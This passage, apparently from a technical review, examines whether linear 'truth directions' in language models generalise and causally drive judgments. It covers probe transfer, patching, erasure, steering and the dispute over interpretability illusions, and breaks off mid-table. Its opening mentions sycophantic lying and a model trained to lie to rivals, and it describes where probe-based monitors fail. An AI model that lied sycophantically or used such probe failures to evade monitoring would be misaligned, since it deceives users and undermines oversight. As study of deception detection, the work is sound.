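The failure on sycophantic lying seems to come partly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, using probes trained on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional truth. On sycophantic lying, the probes scored 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the probes were fit with a stronger penalty on large weights.

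The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0, and one that followed what the user asked for would score near 1. The observed score of 0.55 is close to neither. To succeed both here and on plain statements, the joint probe has to rank true sentences above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them after a request for dishonesty. It therefore classifies honesty as the experimenters define it, which in this domain is the reverse of literal truth. This weakens the case that the joint probe is a universal truth direction, even though it classifies every domain well.

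Poor transfer does not prove that no general direction exists, because many directions can separate the training examples perfectly and the fitting procedure picks only one of them. Jayabahu shows how much this choice can matter in Llama 3.1 8B, using 14 variants of the system prompt in the ally-and-rival game. Probes fitted separately to each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted once under a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. In one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the variant's own probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

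### Measuring agreement between probes

Azizian and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was only moderately related to how well they transferred. Ying and colleagues use a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)).

Here *a* is a probe trained in another domain and *b* is a probe trained in the test domain. The numerator is the covariance of their scores on the test data, so the expression is the correlation between their scores.

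Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the two probes are (1, 0) and (1, 3). Their ordinary cosine is only 0.32, but their scores have a correlation above 0.999 because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the scores much. The variance in real activations is similarly uneven. In Ying and colleagues' data, it is concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

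Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most pairs of domains had an ordinary cosine near zero, including some that transferred almost perfectly, so low ordinary cosines are weak evidence for separate truth signals. They are also less extreme than "orthogonal" suggests, since random directions in spaces this large typically have cosines below 0.02. Low transfer scores are better evidence, because they do not depend on any measure of angle.

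Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the weighted version works so well. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the standard deviation within each class. For Gaussian scores, the AUROC formula given earlier is then Φ(*s*/√2). When the classes are balanced and the best probe for the domain separates them widely, the weighted cosine is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). Both curves rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

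| *s* | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The relation held in three models and for other concepts such as gender, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. It was weaker, with an R² of 0.79, when the test domain's probe was a mean-difference probe. The measure requires labeled data from the test domain, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

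Like AUROC, the weighted cosine does not measure how the model responds to an intervention. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the gradient of the output is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation then raises the output by 1, while adding (1, 3) lowers it by 2, even though the two probes agree almost perfectly as classifiers.

### Layer, task and instruction

How well a truth probe transfers can vary greatly with the layer it is trained on, even for simple statements about cities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements in every layer from 4 onward. But on negated versions, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred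 well only in the middle layers.

The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described help explain the change. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analyzed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

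Probes also transferred poorly when judging a statement took several steps. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. When probes were trained and tested on the same number of cities, scores began to drop at three, where the two-city shortcut of checking whether both are in the country no longer works. A probe trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on three sets of simpler city statements at layer 25, but did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums.

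Some of these low scores may be due more to the model than to the direction. If a model does not compute whether a three-step sum is correct, the direction may have no truth signal to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze the models' answers, so their results cannot show whether this happened. Harder statements were also longer, which may have lowered the scores too.

Adding instructions to the prompt had a mixed effect on generalization. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the resulting directions were almost orthogonal to those found without an instruction, and probes trained without one scored much lower at some layers. But probes trained on arithmetic with an instruction transferred better to city statements that also had one. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:",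 the directions stayed close to those found without any instruction. "Answer:" therefore seems to matter, perhaps because the model is computing its verdict at that token and the probe detects that verdict.

### Longer conversations

A truth probe can fail when the conversation continues after a false statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned true and false statements into short conversations and tested two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to conversations that ended with the falsehood, but very poorly when further small talk followed it.

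The probes used only the activation at the last token, so the signal may have remained at earlier tokens. Adding a closing request to consider truths and lies in the conversation greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A closing request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before testing. A monitor applied to a single conversation in a new format would not have that average.

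The content of a conversation can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, so that the probe would not simply track the expected reply. They then replayed a conversation in which a model makes mystical claims about chakras. The probe still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly, but it ranked false answers about the conversation's own subject above true ones. Training on the opposite-day examples did not prevent this reversal. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the probe had stopped tracking what the model represents as true or the model had come to represent the mystical claims as true.

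### Readable signals and used signals

Once wording is ruled out as the cause, a high transfer score shows that activations in two domains carry a signal that one projection can detect. Garg says that comparing a score with a floor does not test whether the model uses the signal the probe finds. A joint probe may also combine several signals, only some of which affect the output. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a reason their domain-general direction steered poorly.

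In Jayabahu's game, the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie gave rivals a false answer in every test, yet a probe trained on both ally and rival prompts recovered the true value perfectly from layer 4 onward. The prompt states that value, so the probe may be reading a copy that the model carries forward without using.

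## Whether models use the truth value they represent: patching, erasure and shifted premises

To find out whether a model uses the truth value that a probe recovers, researchers have to change the model's activations and measure the effect. They can replace a whole activation, replace only its component along one direction, remove the truth information, or shift the truth value of one statement and check how the model then represents another.

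### Replacing whole activations

Marks and Tegmark used the Chicago and Toronto prompts described earlier to decide which activations to study. They swapped one activation at a time and recorded the log-probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, to measure how much the activation at each token and layer changes the verdict. Swapping activations before the city name has no effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and the model computes each activation only from the current and earlier tokens.

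In LLaMA-2-13B, the influential activations form three groups. One is over the city name and probably encodes which city it is. Another is at the end of the prompt and encodes the verdict. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to these activations, the top tokens included "true", "True" and "TRUE". The third group is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Because activations there influence the verdict and can draw on the whole statement, Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that they store whether the statement is true. They took the activations for their probes from this group, using layer 15 at the full stop in the 13B model.

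Because each swap replaces the whole activation, the map shows which sites affect the output but not which direction at a site produces the effect. At the full stop, the Chicago and Toronto activations may differ in the truth of the statement, the city it mentions, how closely that city is associated with Canada, and how probable the text is.

Swapping one activation for another changes the output by about *g*·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and *g* is the gradient of the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. A large total therefore does not determine the effect of any one part. Suppose Δ = (2, 1) and *g* = (−0.5, 3). Patching the whole activation raises the output by 2. If the truth direction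 is (1, 0), patching along it alone lowers the output by 1, and patching the other coordinate alone raises it by 3.

### Patching along one direction

To test a single direction, a researcher can replace only the component of the activation along it. Let *h*_F be the activation in the false prompt, *h*_T the activation in the true prompt, and *v* a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

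*h*_F + (*v*·*h*_T − *v*·*h*_F) *v*.

For example, if *h*_F = (3, 7), *h*_T = (5, 2) and *v* = (1, 0), the patched activation is (5, 7). It has the true prompt's score along *v* and keeps everything else from the false prompt. This is steering with α set to the difference between the two scores, so α varies from pair to pair.

Researchers can choose *v* from labeled activations, as they do for truth probes, or train it on the effect of the patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains *v* by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model behave as if the input had changed.

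A patch along *v* can succeed even if the model does not normally use *v*, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A patch works only if the two prompts have different scores along *v* and the later layers respond to a change along *v*. These two properties can come from unrelated components of *v*.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first also carries the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it were not always 0, so they call it dormant.

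An input of 1 produces the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching the first or second unit alone leaves the output at 1. But the output does change when we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected first unit with the dormant second unit. The two activations' projections onto this direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

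Patching along the mixed direction works because the difference in the disconnected unit's value determines how much the patch changes the dormant unit. A probe along this direction would also recover the input perfectly. The direction therefore passes both probing and patching tests, even though the dormant unit stays at 0 in an ordinary run and transmits nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right completion is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find two directions encoding which name comes first, one in the hidden units of the feed-forward layer at layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite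 orders. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The component along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, after removing the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
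| The component along the disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing all of the feed-forward layer's activations slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing only their component along one direction pushed it strongly toward the wrong one. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero eliminated most of that effect. The toy network showed the same pattern. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the corresponding part, and Makelov and colleagues think the model really uses that direction.

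Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which every update to a token's activation has to pass through. Most truth probes already use it, but checking for a disconnected part is harder there because no direction in GPT-2's residual stream is disconnected from all later components. Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part relative to three attention heads that earlier work had identified as determining which name the model outputs. Marks and Tegmark did not identify comparable heads for truth, so they had no such components to test against.

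### The dispute over what a working patch shows

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same check rejects directions that everyone accepts. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, the only unit that passes the input on. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check classifies this unit as an illusion too.

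The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of exactly 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. The mixed direction then also gives 5, because a single output responds to only one direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction does better than the third unit, at 2.6 against 1.8. The check therefore cannot expose the mixed direction in this network under either convention. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer writes to 768 coordinates.

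Researchers disagree more deeply about what counts as part of the model's computation. We can describe the first two toy units by their sum and difference instead of as disconnected and dormant. The sum then contributes *x* to the output and the difference contributes −*x*, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. Under this description, the mixed direction does carry the input, and another direction normally cancels it. Wu and colleagues think that finding such directions reveals how the network represents its inputs.

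Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in the toy network, but they think widespread cancellation is unlikely in real models. Their theory predicts a working direction in any feed-forward layer that lies between two components exchanging a signal, whatever that layer does. They found one with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. I find this the better argument, since a method that finds a working direction in a random layer provides little evidence about what training put in a real one.

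Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction in log-odds can be trivial when the two names start out almost equally likely. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the answer, so three with an effect of this size would change it.

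A further objection is overfitting. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, to change one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, into the other, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction should be learned from many examples and tested on new ones. Marks and Tegmark meet that requirement when they learn a direction from statements about cities and apply it to statements about Spanish words.

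Tanyel and Ayvaz add an explanation for how a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. To first order, the effects of the parts add up, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. DAS tends to select such parts because it usually trains with a loss that rewards larger effects without limit. For a movie review in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire final activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Even the trusted direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

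Mean-difference and logistic regression directions do not have this particular problem, because the researcher chooses them without measuring their effect on the output. A dormant component also contributes almost nothing to the mean difference, because it has about the same value in true and false statements.

That safeguard applies only to the domain that supplied the data. A coordinate might distinguish true from false statements about cities but stay constant across statements about Spanish words. If the later layers respond to that coordinate, adding the city direction will change the model's judgments about Spanish words, even though the model does not normally use the coordinate to judge them. Successful steering in a new domain would then show that the direction can change judgments there, but not that the model judges both domains by the same signal.

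### Removing truth information

Patching along a direction tests sufficiency, or whether changing the activation along that direction is enough to change the output. Erasure tests necessity, or whether the output changes when the information is removed. The simplest form of erasure subtracts the activation *h*'s component along a probe's unit vector *v*, leaving *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. The property often remains readable along other directions.

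Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020), repeats the subtraction. A researcher trains a linear classifier, removes the component along its weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Ying and colleagues use INLP when comparing domain-general with domain-specific truth directions.

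In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting any part of an activation can do damage. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

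INLP can remove more than necessary. In the two-coordinate example used earlier, the mean difference is (1, 0), each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The best classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). Removing it leaves a coordinate that still separates true from false with an AUROC of about 0.63, so INLP runs another round, which removes the one remaining dimension. Removing the mean-difference direction instead leaves the second coordinate, which has the same distribution for both classes.

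The mean difference is the right direction to remove because removing it makes the average activation the same in both classes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that when every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor of the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Marks and Tegmark restate this theorem, which holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

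The proof uses the convexity of the loss, which makes any linear predictor's average loss within a class at least as large as its loss at the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its value at the class's average activation, which is the same for every class. Always predicting this value therefore does at least as well as the original predictor. It follows that, with two classes, deleting a single dimension can remove all linearly readable information only if that dimension is the mean difference.

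The guarantee covers a linear predictor's loss but not its AUROC. Suppose five true statements score −4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along a direction, and every false statement scores 0. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, but a random true statement scores above a random false one 80% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.8. A nonlinear classifier might also recover the label after the averages match.

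LEACE itself is a formula for erasing a property while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two classes with mean difference δ, covariance Σ within each class and overall average μ, it replaces *h* with

*h* − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

The expression in brackets measures the activation along the discriminant direction (the filter). This determines how much LEACE subtracts along the mean difference (the pattern). In the two-coordinate example with equal numbers of true and false statements, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second. The average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its overall average.

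To test whether a model uses truth information, researchers can make that information unreadable to a linear probe and check whether the model's verdicts change. If they don't, the model may be using other tokens or a nonlinear signal, or it may never have used the truth information at the intervention site. Makelov and colleagues also mention evidence that normally inactive backup components can take over when a researcher disables another component. If the verdicts do change, the researcher still has to rule out general damage to the model.

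The choice of what to erase can reverse the result. In an earlier example, the gap between a model's verdicts on true and false statements was 1.2. A probe's direction *v* contributed −0.3, and another direction in the same activation contributed 1.5. If the later layers are linear, erasing *v* raises the gap to 1.5, so the model distinguishes true from false statements better without it. Making the average activations for true and false statements equal reduces the gap to zero, because it removes both contributions.

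Erasing a single direction does not reveal the kind of mixture that Makelov and colleagues describe. The table shows the results, in their toy network, of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, and of erasing each direction for an input of 5.

| Direction | Can a probe read the input? | Output after patching | Output after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (disconnected) | Yes | 1 | 5 |
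| Second unit (dormant) | No | 1 | 5 |
| Third unit | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Mixture of first and second | Yes | 5 | 0 |

Erasing the mixture gives the activation (2.5, −2.5, 5). The second unit, which is normally dormant, now contributes −5 and cancels the third unit's contribution. The direction therefore looks necessary, even though the model never uses the second unit in an ordinary run. A better test also checks whether the model could reach the resulting activation without the intervention. It could not reach this one, because no input moves the second unit away from 0.

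Marks and Tegmark use the theorem to support their choice of the mean difference, but they do not test how erasing it affects the model's truth judgments.

### Shifting a premise

If a model uses a truth direction when it reasons, shifting its representation of a premise along that direction should also change its representation of the conclusion. Schouten and colleagues tested this with EntailmentBank, a dataset of grade-school science questions and facts that support the answers. One question asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The prompt gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during that hemisphere's winter, and labels each one "correct". It ends with a hypothesis about whether one of the answers is correct, and the premises support "December" and contradict "June".

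Schouten and colleagues compared directions from several methods, including the mean difference, logistic regression, and their own contrast-consistent reflection, which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite are mirror images. In LLaMA-2-13B, they subtracted each direction from the premises' activations in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They scaled every direction to the same length, the distance between the average true and average false activations. In a reverse version, they labeled the premises "incorrect" and shifted their activations toward "true".

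They then probed the hypothesis along the same direction they had used to shift the premises. The probe gives one probability, *p*⁺, when the answer is labeled correct in the prompt, and another, *p*⁻, when it is labeled incorrect. The final score is (1 + *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)/2, so a high value means the probe favors the answer under both wordings.

Pushing the affirmed premises toward "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses that the premises support and raised the probability of hypotheses that they contradict, as expected. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. The logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the mean difference and contrast-consistent reflection directions, so the length of the push alone does not explain the result.

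In the same model, a mean-difference probe at layer 15 gave supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.85 when the premises were labelled correct in the prompt and 0.59 when the wording was changed to label them incorrect. This fall of 26 points compares with at most about ten from the intervention. The comparison is rough because the two measurements differ in their details, but it suggests that much of a premise's influence doesn't pass through what the intervention changed.

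The rise for contradicted hypotheses is the most informative part of the result. Because the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, it suggests that the model combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis. If later tokens had only copied the added vector from the premises, both kinds would have moved the same way, and the scoring formula would have canceled much of that shift because it subtracts one wording's score from the other's. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions are among the causal mediators of this kind of inference.

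The outcome is a probe reading, so it does not show that the model's answer changed. The later layers might not use the hypothesis's position along the direction to produce the answer. In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues measured the model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to "correct" and "incorrect", and this answer was right 88% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B on EntailmentBank. But they evaluated the shifted premises only with the probe. The intervention also covers a single dataset, so it does not test whether a direction learned in one subject affects inference in another.

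### What each experiment can establish

| Experiment | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a whole activation | Site: the verdict depends on something at this token and layer | Which direction matters, and whether it encodes truth |
| Patch or steer along one direction | Sufficiency: changing this direction is enough to change the output | Whether the model uses the direction in ordinary runs |
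| Erase truth information and measure verdicts | Necessity: the verdict depends on something the erasure removed | Whether a push along the direction moves verdicts the intended way |
| Shift a premise and probe a hypothesis | Internal mediation: the model's representation of one statement affects that of another | Whether the model's answer changes |

A truth direction is causally general if intervening on it is enough to change a model's truth judgments in many domains. Finding a site where truth is represented, or a signal the judgments depend on, can help locate such a direction. Showing causal generality, however, requires a direction from one domain that shifts judgments the intended way in others. Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of test in their steering experiments, with normalized indirect effects of up to 0.97 in LLaMA-2-13B.

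## Adding a truth direction to statements and contexts it was not learned from

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of causal transfer by adding directions learned from other kinds of text to translation statements such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". The directions came from statements about cities, comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and text that makes no factual claim but ends in a likely or an unlikely token.

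Each prompt to LLaMA-2 contained a false translation labeled FALSE, a true one labeled TRUE, and then the test statement followed by "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of the test statement to make the model judge false statements true, and subtracted it to make the model judge true statements false. They had chosen this site by patching.

The table gives the normalized indirect effect (NIE) of each push, which is the share of the gap between verdicts on true and false statements that the push closes.

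| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
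| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, adding the mean-difference direction from either city statements or "larger than" statements closed most of the gap in the model's verdicts on Spanish words. The direction that logistic regression learned from the same city statements closed only 13% of the gap for false statements, even though the two city probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

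The contrast nearly disappears in the 70B model. The two city directions had almost the same effect on false statements, and the logistic regression direction had the larger effect on true ones. Every direction learned from true and false statements closed at least 89% of the gap when it pushed toward FALSE, but only 54% to 81% when it pushed toward TRUE. Perhaps disturbing the 70B model in any direction makes it answer FALSE more often. Adding a random direction of the same length would test this, but the published results don't include that test.

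Patching had shown that the 70B model gathers information about a whole statement at the final punctuation when the statement is about cities, but not when it is about Spanish words. Steering at the end of the statement still changed the model's truth judgments about Spanish words. The later layers therefore seem to respond to a truth direction at a position where the model may not ordinarily store the truth of these statements.

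### Unequal step lengths

Part of the advantage of the mean difference in the 13B model may come from a longer push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each step so that, according to the probe itself, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let μ₋ and μ₊ be the average false and true activations in the training data, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ their difference, and *w* the probe's direction. The step is *cw*, where *c* satisfies

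*w*·(μ₋ + *cw*) = *w*·μ₊.

Solving for *c* gives *c* = *w*·δ / |*w*|², so the step *cw* is the projection of the mean difference δ onto the probe's direction *w*. Its length is |δ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between *w* and δ. For the mean-difference probe, *w* equals δ, so the step is δ itself. For a logistic regression probe, the step is shorter whenever *w* points in a different direction from δ.

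In the earlier two-coordinate example, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the unit-length discriminant direction is (0.743, −0.669). Under the rule, the step has length 1 along the mean difference and length 0.743 along the discriminant direction, so the discriminant step is (0.552, −0.497). If the gradient is (1, 1), this step raises the output by 0.055, compared with 0.074 for a full unit step along the discriminant direction.

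Logistic regression's shorter step could explain about 30% of the difference between 0.13 and 0.77, and its tilt the rest. This estimate assumes that only the part of a push along δ affects the verdict, in proportion to its size. Logistic regression's effect is then multiplied by cos φ because its step is shorter, and by cos φ again because its step is tilted. If cos² φ equals the observed ratio, 0.13/0.77, then cos φ is about 0.41. That is plausible, since Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 for probe directions in newer models. With steps of equal length, logistic regression would have scored 0.41 × 0.77, or about 0.32. That is 0.19 higher than its actual score, or about 30% of the 0.64 difference.

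A looser calculation requires no assumption about which part of the push matters, only that doubling the length of a step doubles its effect. Making the steps equal in length would then raise the score from 0.13 to 0.28 if the cosine is 0.46, and to 0.52 if it is 0.25. Step length would explain between a quarter and three fifths of the difference. To explain all of it, the cosine would have to be 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. However, the effect need not be proportional to step length. If the model starts out confident that a statement is false, a short push may hardly change the probabilities while a longer one changes them a lot, and step length would then explain more of the difference.

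The same rule makes logistic regression look better in the 70B result. Its step there was also no longer than the mean difference, yet it had nearly the same effect on false statements. Logistic regression therefore had the larger effect per unit of length, unless the two directions were almost parallel. This makes the 13B result weak evidence that mean differences steer better in general.

The size of a single step also understates the total push. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for experiments on model internals, reproduced the 13B result for cities and their negations, with NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98 compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. Its code adds the full mean difference at two token positions in each of layers 8 to 14, or 14 times per statement. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so an activation at layer 14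 can contain up to seven copies of the vector, though the layers in between may partly cancel them. An NIE near 1 may therefore require a push several times larger than the ordinary distance between true and false statements.

Other researchers set the size of the push differently. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one fixed step size had very different effects across probes, and it bases the size on the standard deviation of each probe's scores. It also compares the change in the log-probability of correct tokens with the change for random tokens, so a push that only shifts the whole output distribution doesn't count as an effect on truth. Sadeghi and Becker avoid the step-size problem by comparing directions at an equal side effect.

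### Adding opposite statements to the training data

In the 13B model, training on city statements together with their opposites raised the mean difference's NIE on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85. Doing the same with number comparisons lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the probe became more accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

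Some algebra helps to locate the loss. Let δ_L be the mean difference for "larger than" statements and δ_S the one for "smaller than" statements. The two sets are the same size and each is half true, so the mean difference of the combined set is the average of the two, *t* = (δ_L + δ_S)/2. If *f* = (δ_L − δ_S)/2, then

δ_L = *t* + *f* and δ_S = *t* − *f*.

The vector *t* represents what the two sets have in common, and *f* represents what they don't. The latter would include features such as "the first number is larger", which correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. If their effects are additive, *t* contributed 0.26 to the NIE of the "larger than" direction and *f* contributed the remaining 0.45. Nearly two thirds of that direction's effect on Spanish words would then come from something that "smaller than" statements don't share.

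For cities, the same calculation assigns 0.85 to the part that negated statements share and −0.08 to the rest. For number comparisons in the 70B model, it assigns 0.66 to the shared part and 0.01 to the rest. These figures are rough because the effects of large pushes don't add up exactly.

Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations fit this account. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions, so averaging the two mean differences should cancel much of their length. In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction, so little should cancel. The combined direction in the 13B model might therefore have had a higher NIE with a larger step. A low NIE at one step size could mean either that the direction has little effect or that it needed a larger step.

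The direction learned from likely and unlikely text raises a similar problem. It classifies truth poorly, but the mean-difference version reached an NIE of 0.70 in the 13B model, while logistic regression on the same text produced a direction with an NIE of only 0.05. The difference between likely and unlikely endings sets the length of the mean-difference step, and that difference is unrelated to how far apart true and false statements are. Some of the 0.70 could therefore come from the length of the step.

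A direction that only biases the model toward answering TRUE would also pass both halves of the test. To rule this out, an experimenter could ask "Is this statement false?", where a direction that makes the model judge the statement true should lower the probability of "yes".

Researchers who study causal inference call an effect transportable if they can justify applying it in a setting other than the one where they found it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the term to steering, noting that a vector that induces honesty on one set of prompts may not do so on others. Marks and Tegmark showed that a truth direction learned from statements about cities and numbers transfers to plain statements about Spanish words, but they tested only this target and one family of models. The reproduction uses the same target and the same 13B model, so it confirms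 the measurement but does not extend it to other targets or models.

### Cones of truth directions

More than one direction may change a model's truth judgments. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of such directions, called cones, in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular unit vectors, with no negative weights. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. Other researchers had already used such cones to describe how models refuse requests.

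The models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. Yu and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- Adding the vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes".
- Removing the component along the vector from the activations for a true statement should make the model answer "No".
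- The intervention should hardly change the model's responses to unrelated instructions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 30 tokens.

They first tried single directions at each layer and found the strongest effects at 60% to 75% of the model's depth and at the last token. They then built cones with up to five dimensions and drew 64 random directions from each. Their "answer switching rate" is the share of correctly answered statements that the model gets wrong after they remove a direction. The table gives the average rate, in percent, for each cone size, with the mean difference alone in the first row.

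| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
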